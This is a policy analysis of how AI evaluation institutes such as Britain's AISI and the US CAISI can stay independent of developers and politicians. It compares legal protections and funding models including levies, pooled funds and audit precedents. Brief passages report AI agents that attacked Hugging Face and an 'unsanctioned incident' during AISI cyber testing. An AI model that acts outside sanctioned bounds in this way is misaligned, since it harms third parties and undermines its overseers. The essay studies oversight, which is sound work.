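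For people still in public posts, the government relies partly on private declarations of interests. In 2024 someone filed a Freedom of Information request about the interests of Saul Klein and Clifford, describing them as shareholders in Faculty, a British AI company, who held posts in the science ministry and its agencies. The ministry had said that both men had declared all relevant conflicts to its most senior official. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) records that the ministry released only part of the information. A private declaration lets a manager keep someone away from a test, but readers of the results can't tell whether the manager did so.

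Neither Clifford nor Booth-Smith joined Anthropic from AISI, and their cases don't show how often AISI's testers leave for developers. The cases also don't show what British, American or EU rules require of an ordinary tester who owns shares in a developer or wants to work for one.

### Has an institute softened a finding to keep its access?

An institute's director could be tempted to soften a finding without being corrupt. Suppose she expects to test ten more models from a developer and thinks publishing an embarrassing result would raise the risk of losing access to all of them by ten percentage points. On average, publishing would mean testing one fewer model. If the developer has already fixed the fault, she may decide that publishing isn't worth it. Each decision might be reasonable, but after several of them the public would have too favourable a view of the developer.

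Developers also lose something if they refuse to work with an institute. AISI and CAISI test their products at taxpayers' expense, and OpenAI says it values the institutes' knowledge of national security. A refusal can also be embarrassing. Anthropic's refusal over Mythos 5.1 led to newspaper reports and a letter to Parliament within weeks. A developer might therefore tolerate a good deal of criticism before shutting an institute out.

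Neither the coverage of AISI's lost access nor OpenAI's account of the joint tests documents a case of an institute softening or delaying a finding to please a developer. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that critics worry about officials altering or muting CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry, but this is not a known case. In the closest documented example, which comes from outside government, the METR and Redwood investigators admitted that they had considered how companies might react to a harsh report.

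AISI's published work is some evidence that it isn't trying hard to please developers. It published unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra even though OpenAI helps pay for its Alignment Project. Its staff have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

But published reports can't show what an institute left out, and AISI's staff might not be free to say. Mint reports that they work under strict non-disclosure agreements. The agreements protect secrets that developers would otherwise not share, but they could also stop a tester from revealing that a manager had weakened a report.

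Delays in publishing findings are also hard to interpret. An institute may hold back a finding while the developer fixes the fault, because publishing at once would help attackers, or it may do so to spare the developer embarrassment during a launch. It could cite security in either case. AISI could make the difference easier to see by setting a publication date before each test and publicly explaining any late report.

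## Does government funding make an institute independent?

CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of AI models in June 2026 under pressure from the government that funds it. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, among the officials who told CAISI to stop. Meanwhile, OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, was telling the administration how important the centre was. Both claims come from unnamed people familiar with the matter.

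Public funding protects an institute's budget from the developers, but it leaves politicians in charge of that budget, the director's job and the website.

### What happened to CAISI in 2026

CAISI began the year with $10 million from Congress, the same amount it had received under President Biden, so its flat budget is weak evidence of political pressure.

In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director of CAISI. That was probably too soon for poor performance to be the reason, and according to Hindustan Times, some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to help manage CAISI. The source is one unnamed Commerce Department official, quoted by The Information and relayed by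 Reuters. If the official is right, the White House was helping to run CAISI before any of its reports stopped.

On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test new models before release. Reuters checked the department's website and found that the announcement was gone by 11 May (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The department gave no reason. The Wall Street Journal's sources said White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished an executive order on AI security.

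President Trump signed that order on 2 June. In it, he asks developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before other partners get them, and he rules out compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Officials told CAISI to publish nothing while agencies put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing models, but some officials complained that the order had given CAISI's work to a new group.

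The pause lasted much longer than a few weeks. By early August the White House had reportedly met its deadline for a testing framework but had not said publicly what the framework contained, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. That month, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. Five Democratic senators also complained that the administration's limits on access to AI models were unpredictable, and asked for rules set by statute.

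In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, whose leaders report to him and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Eight days later, The Information reported the plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI was still not publishing its research. The head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

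The missing web page, the two directors' departures and the end of the reports are public. The claims about who gave the orders, and why, come from unnamed sources. The accounts from three news organisations fit together well, but they may rely on some of the same people. Officials who lost influence over AI testing also had a reason to describe the change as a power grab. None of the news organisations reported that anyone altered a finding.

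### Could closeness to the White House help?

Some people think the move would give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reports. CAISI lacked influence when it was further away. When the administration restricted two of Anthropic's models, Politico named seven officials who had weighed in on the response, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, was not among them. Transformer reports that he held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, and that CAISI's tests seem to have had little effect on what happened. A White House official told The Information that the reason for moving CAISI's leaders closer was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

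The argument about money also has some support. Kratsios told Congress in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", as FedScoop reported, and a president's adviser can press for a larger budget more effectively than a laboratory manager. But Congress had not increased CAISI's funding by November, seven months after Kratsios and Cairncross may have begun helping to manage it. In that time CAISI lost its public reports and a second director. It may have gained influence in private.

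The White House also has an interest in the results. David Sacks, then one of its AI advisers, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. The Commerce Department has a similar conflict because its main mission is economic growth. Moving CAISI between the two therefore does not make it more independent.

Political control can affect what the public learns even if every published number is correct. The president's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and in 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates".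 The tests may have been sound, but if politicians choose which developers' faults an institute reports, readers will get a distorted picture of the other developers.

### Why does AISI still publish?

AISI has no more legal protection than CAISI. It has no statute of its own and, as a directorate of a ministry, is legally part of that ministry. British ministers have already changed its name, dropped bias as a subject of its work, cut its annual budget and announced its move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. They could presumably also tell it to stop publishing, since no Act of Parliament prevents this.

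Yet AISI published an account of its own July incident a week after discovering it. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) quotes AISI's admission that "our evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour". The admission was embarrassing for both AISI and the ministry. CAISI, which had reported no such failure, was not allowed to publish even its routine work.

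AISI's usefulness to the rest of the government probably protects it. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Transformer reports that AISI regularly finds weaknesses other agencies miss. Its people also have powerful connections. Jade Leung advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became AISI's interim director in September 2025. A minister who silenced AISI would have to explain the decision to colleagues who rely on its work.

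AISI's budget gives it some protection too, because the ministry has published its spending plan up to March 2030. A minister who wanted to punish AISI for a report by cutting its budget would have to change that plan in public. Members of Parliament also pay attention, as de Zoete's letter to a committee about his lost access to Mythos 5.1 showed. Because AISI mostly criticises American models, a harsh report may cause less political trouble for a British minister than for an American one, although Britain wants investment from the companies that make those models.

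AISI publishes and CAISI doesn't, apparently because British leaders have so far wanted AISI to publish. A new prime minister could quickly change that. Closeness to the head of government doesn't explain the difference, since AISI is the closer of the two. Its technology chief already advises the prime minister, and the whole institute is due to join the prime minister's office, while CAISI has an informal reporting line.

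### Which laws would limit political control?

A founding statute makes an institute harder to abolish or redirect. CAISI began with an executive order by Biden, and in June 2025 Lutnick announced its new name and tasks, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*. If Congress had written the name and tasks into law, he would have needed another law to change them. But a statute does not guarantee enough staff to do the tasks well.

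Directors are better protected if they have a fixed term and ministers can remove them only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. A five-year term would normally outlast the government that made the appointment. With this protection, Burns could not have been dismissed just for his former job at Anthropic. However, American courts might not uphold it. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. CAISI's director has no comparable power over companies, which might make the protection easier to defend, but a president could still dismiss the director first and defend the dismissal in court later.

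Multi-year funding stops a government from using each annual budget as a reward or a threat. It protects an institute best if the money is already in the institute's account or comes automatically from a fixed source. A published plan, such as the British one, protects an institute less because ministers can revise the plan.

A duty to publish removes the choice that officials made for CAISI in June, but the Pentagon's weapons-testing office shows its limits. The law requires the office to put its annual reports to Congress online. In 2026 it moved all of them behind a login that requires a Defense Department access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). A defense official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build a profile of American weaknesses from the reports. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had already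 cut about 74% of the office's staff and nearly 80% of its budget.

A duty to publish needs someone who can enforce it. Two members of Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, demanded an explanation from Hegseth. The test of accountability that Rost uses requires that outsiders be able to see what an official does, make the official justify it, and impose consequences if the answer is bad. Warren and Norcross could see a breach of the law and ask about it, but their letter could not restore the reports. The legal duty still helped them, because they could accuse Hegseth's department of breaking a rule, whereas members of Congress who asked about CAISI's missing reports could complain only that a voluntary practice had ended.

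Regular reports give legislators information they might otherwise get only after a scandal. They are most useful if the institute's director writes them, since a minister has little reason to report that the ministry suppressed something.

### What H.R. 9363 would protect

H.R. 9363, the House bill on CAISI, contains some of these protections. The table is based on the June 2026 text in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026).

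| Protection | CAISI under H.R. 9363 | AISI today |
|---|---|---|
| Founding statute | Yes, but it expires after five years | None |
| Fixed term and removal only for cause | None | None in statute |
| Multi-year funding | $20m a year authorised for fiscal 2027 to 2032, but Congress must still vote the money | £60m a year planned to March 2030 |
| Duty to publish | None: the director "may" publish evaluations | None in statute, but AISI publishes in practice |
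| Reports to the legislature | Once a year, from the commerce secretary | None in statute, but the director has written to a committee |

Under H.R. 9363, the commerce secretary would appoint the director through the head of NIST, and the director would need suitable experience. A broader draft law also leaves the appointment to the secretary, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). H.R. 9363 would also let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil-service pay rules. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing that limit but withdrew the amendment, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

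Transformer argues that a law would help insulate CAISI from political influence. A law would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would have changed less about the events of 2026. If H.R. 9363 had been in force that January, the administration could still have removed Burns in April, because the bill gives the director no fixed term. It could still have taken down the testing agreements in May, because the bill doesn't require CAISI to publish them. In June the director could have refused to stop publishing, because the bill leaves that decision to the director, but the secretary could then have replaced them with someone more obedient. The bill would even have given the director a legal route to the White House, by allowing direct reports to the National Security Council and Kratsios's office.

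H.R. 9363 would also bar CAISI from publishing information supplied by a developer without the developer's consent, and bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the developer. This could encourage companies to share more. But a developer might be able to keep a fault secret if a tester found it by reading a confidential training record. The bill does not specify whether a test result counts as the developer's information when the developer supplied only the model, so CAISI's lawyers would have to settle that before CAISI published anything critical.

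The House science committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously in June. By 17 September the full House had not voted on it, and Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The unanimous committee vote suggests that a new version could pass, and its sponsors could use the reintroduction to add the missing protections for the director and the reports.

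The changes announced for AISI are not a British equivalent. They would give it an extra £120 million and move it to the prime minister's office, a more powerful backer, but they would not protect it from that office.

### Would independence cost an institute its access?

An institute needs secret information for some of its work. Its biologists may need to know what an intelligence agency has learned about a terrorist group, and ministers may not share plans with a director they cannot dismiss. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, says that private testing organisations lack the security clearances to replace government reviews, MeriTalk reports. AISI's influence seems to come partly from staff whom the prime minister and the intelligence agencies trust.

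CAISI's experience is a good reason to doubt that an institute must give up its independence to get access. The administration could remove CAISI's director at will, yet it still left him out of the discussion about Anthropic's models. Until recently, the Pentagon's testing office had a better arrangement. It worked inside the military and reviewed secret weapons programmes, yet it published legally required reports for years. The statute that protects a director's job can also provide clearances and a right to attend meetings. H.R. 9363 would grant that right by giving the director a place in any White House process on AI policy that involves several agencies.

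The law cannot guarantee that the director will be included in discussions before a meeting. A prime minister will probably speak more freely to an adviser he chose and can replace, so an independent director may hear about some decisions late. This drawback is much smaller if the law protects only the institute's findings and the director's job, because ministers could still choose most of the institute's priorities and ask it for confidential advice.

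Gottheimer's own bill would have developers give their models to the National Security Agency (NSA) for review. NSA testers would have more access to secrets than CAISI's, but the public would probably learn less. CAISI could share findings with outside researchers because it was a civilian agency, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that such sharing was unlikely to continue under the security agencies.

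Some findings have to stay secret, such as a working recipe for a weapon. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary, and an institute could report its tests in the same way. The director would write both parts and send them to a committee whose members are allowed to read secret material. An official could try to hide an embarrassing result in the annex, but the committee would see it and could ask why it was classified.

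## How can developers pay for evaluation without controlling it?

A developer that hires its own evaluator can replace it with a more lenient one. One reason to charge developers anyway is that ministers can silence an institute that taxpayers fund. Developers can also afford to pay, and their products create the need for testing. Several older industries have tried to make companies pay for inspections without letting them control the inspectors. Economists have studied one attempt, involving polluting factories in western India, unusually well.

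### Gujarat's pollution auditors

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in India, ordered highly polluting plants to hire outside auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution board. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure, and an auditor who filed a false report risked being barred from auditing. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and nobody trusted the results. According to a Harvard Kennedy School case study, a group of industrialists sued in 2005 to end the audits, complaining that the board had never acted on the reports. The court ruled against them in 2010 and ordered the board to use the reports.

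*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so some auditors were presumably skipping some measurements.

The researchers took all 473 plants in two regions that needed such an audit and randomly moved 233 of them to a new system for two years. These plants each had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'.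 The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked some of the plants still on the old system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut that share to about 6%.

The plants also polluted 28% less, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the economists' own research network, J-PAL. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the pollution board kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants. Honest reports therefore changed behaviour under a regulator that already could, and sometimes did, shut plants down.

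Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully when the pool paid them than when the plants did. This suggests that the auditors' honesty depended heavily on how they got their work and pay, so choosing evaluators of good character would not be enough.

The experiment can't show which change mattered most, because every plant on the new system got all of them together. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. An auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee if nobody repeated the readings, and could still win future work by being known as lenient if auditors weren't randomly assigned.

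The experiment also did not test a levy, because the money in the pool came from funds the researchers had raised, not from the plants. Gujarat required plants to pay when it made the new system a statewide rule in 2015. J-PAL reports that plants now pay a fixed price for their audits and that software assigns the auditors at random.

Two differences make the result harder to apply to AI. An engineer can repeat a pollution reading with the same equipment at the same pipe, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and honestly disagree. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. If only three evaluators can test a frontier model, random assignment will soon send each of them back to the same developer, and the evaluators and developer will get to know each other well. The state's history also matters. 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds studies of development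 programmes, cautions that Gujarat's courts had an unusual record of supervising pollution control.

### Enron, bond ratings and drug reviews

Arthur Andersen is the best-known example of an auditor failing while paid by its client. It approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Making environmental audits honest*, cite Enron's auditors as outsiders who were more loyal to the client than to the public. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit would have put more than the audit fee at risk.

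Experts at a workshop on AI risk saw the same danger and thought that no organisation should both provide services to a developer and audit it (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Anthropic has set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture, according to Kalkar and colleagues. If that practice also sold Anthropic advice, it would be in much the same position as Andersen.

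Andersen's collapse is also evidence against relying on reputation alone. The firm had far more to lose than Enron's fees, but that risk didn't make it careful enough, and the scandal destroyed it. But one case can't show how often auditors slant their reports. Credit ratings offer better evidence, because agencies have rated thousands of bonds under different payment systems.

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s the borrowers that issue the bonds have mostly paid. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares two agencies that made this change at different times. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's in 1974. Between those dates, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it too began charging issuers, its ratings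 rose and the difference disappeared. Its ratings rose most for weaker bonds and for those on which it could expect larger fees.

Two later studies, both cited by Duflo and colleagues, support this. Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that the gap between their ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied ratings of bundled loans within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that handled new business, and the difference between the two predicted later downgrades.

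At least one study found that the conflict did little harm. Covitz and Harrison (2003) examined whether rating agencies delayed downgrades to please the issuers that paid them, and concluded that the agencies cared more about their reputation. But their data came from before the boom in mortgage securities. During the boom, a bank that wanted the top rating could try another agency if the first refused. An AI evaluator with five possible clients is in a position closer to that of the agencies in the boom, because it depends on each client far more than an agency that rates thousands of ordinary companies depends on any one of them.

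Drug companies pay for much of their own regulation in the United States. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, they pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which uses its own staff to review their drugs. A company can't take its U.S. application to a more lenient agency. But in return for the fees, the FDA accepted target deadlines for its decisions, which it negotiates with the industry every five years before Congress renews the law.

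Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA drug approvals bunched just before the deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems, such as withdrawals and severe warnings, than drugs approved at other times. The study suggests that time pressure made the final discussions worse.

However, patients also die when slow reviews delay drugs that work. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that faster access under the fee law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even on a very pessimistic assumption, they put the loss from drugs that later proved unsafe at about 56,000 years. So the fees may have done much more good than harm overall, even though the deadlines made some decisions worse.

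An AI institute could charge fees as the FDA does, but without agreeing to deadlines in return. The FDA's fees paid for more reviewers, which would help an institute too. But if developers could negotiate a one-week limit on testing in exchange for their money, the institute might find fewer problems even with twice the staff. The case for speed is also weaker for most AI models than for a new cancer drug, since customers can usually use the previous model while they wait.

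### Who sets the fee, picks the evaluator and can cut the money?

These cases suggest that it matters less whose money pays for an evaluation than who controls the payment. The table compares seven arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the amount | Who picks the evaluator | Who can cut the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation (AISI) | Ministers and Parliament | The institute uses its own staff | Ministers and Parliament |
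| Levy for an overseer of auditors (PCAOB, US) | The overseer, with a regulator's approval | Each company picks its own auditor | The regulator or Congress |
| Inspection fees (US nuclear plants) | The regulator, within a budget from Congress | The regulator uses its own staff | Congress |
| User fees (FDA) | Congress, after the FDA negotiates with industry | The FDA uses its own staff | Congress |
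| Review that a regulator orders ("skilled person", UK) | The price of the work the regulator orders | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The regulator, by ordering fewer reviews |
| Irrevocable trust (Meta's Oversight Board) | Meta | The board's own members do the work | Meta, by adding no more money |
| Compulsory pooled fund (proposed for AI) | A fund administrator, with a public body's approval | A committee of the fund | The legislature |

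General taxation is the simplest arrangement and keeps developers away from the money altogether. Its weakness is the political control that CAISI experienced.

A levy can reduce developers' control over evaluation if the law fixes how much each company pays and where the money goes. The American Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal, is funded by fees that public companies and stockbrokers must pay or face legal action. It inspects the work of their auditors and can fine those auditors. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, approves the PCAOB's budget.

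Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. Such a body would be useful, but the PCAOB's levy pays only for the overseer. American companies still choose and pay the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, and Congress declined. A PCAOB for AI could punish lenient evaluators, but developers would still have a reason to hire them.

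Nuclear inspection is closer to what an AI institute would need. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses, through annual fees and hourly charges for inspecting individual plants. The inspectors work for the commission, so a plant's owner pays for an inspection but doesn't choose who carries it out. Congress still decides how much the commission may spend, so its total budget remains under political control.

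New York could collect money from AI developers by extending a levy it already runs. Its Department of Financial Services charges its operating costs to the firms it regulates, with insurers paying their part in proportion, under a law reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Assessments to defray operating expenses of the department*. The state has put its new AI oversight office in the same department, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

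In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or insurer to undergo a review by an outside expert, whom the law calls a "skilled person". The authority appoints the expert or approves the firm's choice, and the firm pays either way. A similar power would suit investigations of AI incidents. OpenAI let METR and Redwood study one week of the attack on Hugging Face, and it chose the week. A regulator with this power could have set the dates itself and made OpenAI pay for the review. But a regulator uses the power only when it already suspects something, so these reviews can't replace routine tests.

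A developer can also give up control of its money voluntarily. Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes from its platforms. The money goes through a trust, and Meta can't take it back. The trust began with $130 million for six years, or nearly $22 million a year. Its trustees serve fixed terms, and nobody can end a board member's contract without the trustees' consent, so Meta can't dismiss a member on its own for ruling against it.

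But the protection lasts only as long as the money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats evaluators as controlling their resources if the provider cannot withdraw those resources during the funded period. Grants from charities pass this test, but credits from a technology company pass only in part. Meta's trust would pass for its first six years. After that, the board depends on Meta to add more money, and its members know this. A trust for AI evaluation would be much safer if the developer had to replace each year's spending several years ahead.

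Developers could also pool their money so that no evaluator depended on a single developer. Kalkar and colleagues describe two such pools in other fields. Clothing brands jointly fund factory safety work under the International Accord and pay on a sliding scale. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both carmakers and the US Environmental Protection Agency, and keeps the committee that oversees its research separate from the one that reviews the results. Brands can leave the Accord, though, and developers could likewise leave a voluntary AI pool when its evaluators found something embarrassing.

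Insurers are another possible source of money. Brundage and colleagues point out that an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate evaluation more than a flattering one. That argument works only if insurers cover the risk. Some have been asking governments to let them exclude AI from their policies, which would leave them little reason to pay for preventing an AI disaster. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model for now, because the evidence is too limited.

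### The pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose

Kalkar and colleagues have proposed the most detailed plan for a compulsory pool. The pool would pay independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private evaluators that a public body licenses or designates to check AI systems. Several American states have begun to create IVOs, but California's law, for example, does not require developers to use one. If evaluations stay voluntary and developers pay for them directly, IVOs will compete for the approval of the companies they test.

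The plan separates three jobs. An oversight body decides which organisations qualify as IVOs and checks their work. A fund administrator collects the money, assigns each evaluation and pays for it. The IVO does the testing. The administrator would sit under the oversight body but have its own governance, and neither developers nor IVOs would have any say in running it.

Legislation would require companies to pay into a fund in advance. Each developer's fee would depend on how much work its evaluations are expected to take, based on factors such as how many model families it has, how much it changes them and how complex they are to test. A public body would approve the fees and the fund's budget, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and an outside auditor would check and publish the accounts every year.

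The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- **Core verification** pays for the planned evaluations and for monitoring.
- **A protected reserve** pays for repeating tests and responding to incidents, and neither the developers nor the original evaluator can veto its use.
- **Shared methods and new entrants** covers training, better testing methods and grants that help new evaluators start.
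- **Public reporting** pays for summaries of what the evaluations found across the industry.
- **Administration and oversight** covers security, appeals, audits and the work of assigning evaluators.

An IVO would submit an evaluation plan to bid for an assignment. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would reject bidders that lacked the necessary skill or security before comparing prices. If several bidders passed, the committee could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but could not request a different one in the hope of a more favorable report.

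The fund would pay the IVO in stages, for example when it had collected the data and when it delivered the final report. The payment would be the same whatever the IVO found, with no bonus for finding more faults. If the oversight body judged an evaluation unsound, the IVO would have to redo the analysis at its own expense. An IVO that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new work and could lose its licence.

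As in Gujarat, evaluators would be paid centrally and assigned by an outside body. But Gujarat chose auditors by lot and paid them all a fixed price, whereas the proposed committee would judge competing bids. Judging bids is sensible when a test needs specialists, such as biologists, but developers could lobby the committee. The committee could reduce this problem by drawing lots among the bids that meet its requirements.

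The plan's checks on the evaluators may also be weaker. The oversight body would examine some evaluations at random, but the reserve would pay to repeat a test only when documented evidence justified it. An evaluator who quietly skipped the hardest scenarios might leave no such evidence. In Gujarat, every auditor knew that someone might repeat any reading. The fund could copy this by repeating, say, one evaluation in five, regardless of the first result. This would raise the cost of testing by about a fifth and give evaluators a strong reason to do the work properly the first time.

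Anthropic's own draft legislation is less developed. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that the bill would put independent evaluators under the US Commerce Department but that AI companies might pay their salaries, which it calls a conflict of interest. The severity of the conflict would depend on details that the fund's designers try to settle. The evaluators would resemble nuclear inspectors if the department hired them and billed the companies under a fixed rule, but they would be closer to Gujarat's old auditors if a developer negotiated the salaries of the people testing its models.

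### A £100 million levy on five developers

Suppose Britain wanted £100 million a year for evaluation and charged five developers in proportion to what they spend on computing. The invented spending figures in this table total £50 billion, so a levy of 0.2% would raise the money.

| Developer | Computing spend | Levy from all five | A leaves, same rate | A leaves, same total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
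| A | £20bn | £40m | £0 | £0 |
| B | £12bn | £24m | £24m | £40m |
| C | £10bn | £20m | £20m | £33.3m |
| D | £6bn | £12m | £12m | £20m |
| E | £2bn | £4m | £4m | £6.7m |
| **Total** | **£50bn** | **£100m** | **£60m** | **£100m** |

If A stops selling in Britain and the law fixes the rate, the evaluator loses 40% of its income. A could benefit from this without leaving. After an unwelcome report, it could tell a minister that it might leave, and everyone involved would understand that the evaluator's staff might lose their jobs.

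If the law fixes the total instead, the evaluator keeps its £100 million, but the rate rises to 0.33% and the other four developers pay two thirds more. They would object, with some justification, that their bills grew because a competitor left. If B also left, the rate would rise to 0.56%. These are still small fractions of what the companies spend, so the levy alone seems unlikely to drive them out one after another.

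A reserve would give the evaluator time to adjust if a developer left. If the levy raised an extra £10 million a year for four years, the reserve would hold £40 million, enough to replace A's contribution for one year without raising anyone's bill. Collecting the levy in advance would also help, because a developer that left in June would already have paid until the following spring.

The evaluator would have less work after A left, but perhaps not 40% less. A's agents could still attack a British hospital from a data centre abroad, and British companies might still use A's models through a foreign supplier. The evaluator would need to study those models without A's help, which could cost more.

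If A refused to pay instead of leaving, it would still owe the money. The law could add interest and fines, and could forbid A to sell its models in Britain until it paid. The evaluator should not have to wait for the courts to get its money. If a case lasted two years, A could withhold £80 million, twice what the reserve holds. The Treasury could advance what the reserve couldn't cover and recover it from A later. The evaluator should also continue to test A's models during the dispute, since otherwise a developer could escape testing by not paying for it.

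A developer should not be able to avoid the charge by moving its headquarters. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, has proposed a European levy to support the arts. ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy* reports that it would apply to every commercial provider that markets or operates AI models in Europe, wherever it is based. Under such a rule, a developer could avoid the charge only by giving up its European customers.

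Mensch would charge a share of revenue, which is easier to check than computing use. A tax on profits would raise very little, because many AI companies don't make any. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) makes this point about a far larger tax that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. His bill would apply to AI companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million, even those losing money.

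A fee based on revenue would miss a developer that trains a dangerous model and uses it only internally, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A fee based on computing spend would cover that model, but a company such as Google, which designs its own chips, could set a low internal price for using them. Counting chip-hours at a standard price would prevent this. The fee should also cover every use of computing. Brundage and colleagues warn against relying on the computing used in a model's initial training, because later training and the computing used to run the model have become more important.

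### Capture, small firms and taxpayers

Critics of a levy reasonably object that an industry that pays for its inspector will come to influence it. The example shows how one large payer could do this, and a group of payers could lobby whoever approves the fees. The FDA regularly negotiates with drug companies, which gives the industry an official opportunity to ask for something in return. Parliament could reduce the risk by writing the levy formula into law, giving developers no vote on the budget and letting the evaluator keep its reserve.

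A levy could also bias evaluators toward alarm, because an institute whose income depends on public fear of AI has a reason to find something frightening every year. Paying no bonus for finding faults would help, as would having a second team try to reproduce some of the alarming findings as well as some of the reassuring ones.

The burden on small firms depends mainly on where the levy starts. A proposed New York law, the RAISE Act 2.0, would cover developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. It would require them to have an annual outside safety audit. A start-up with 20 employees would fall far below that threshold.

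However, a threshold can mean that one extra pound of spending brings a large bill. Charging only for spending above the threshold avoids this. If each of the five developers paid nothing on its first £1 billion, the rate would have to rise from 0.2% to about 0.22% to raise the same total. E's bill would fall from £4 million to £2.2 million, while A's would rise from £40 million to £42.2 million.

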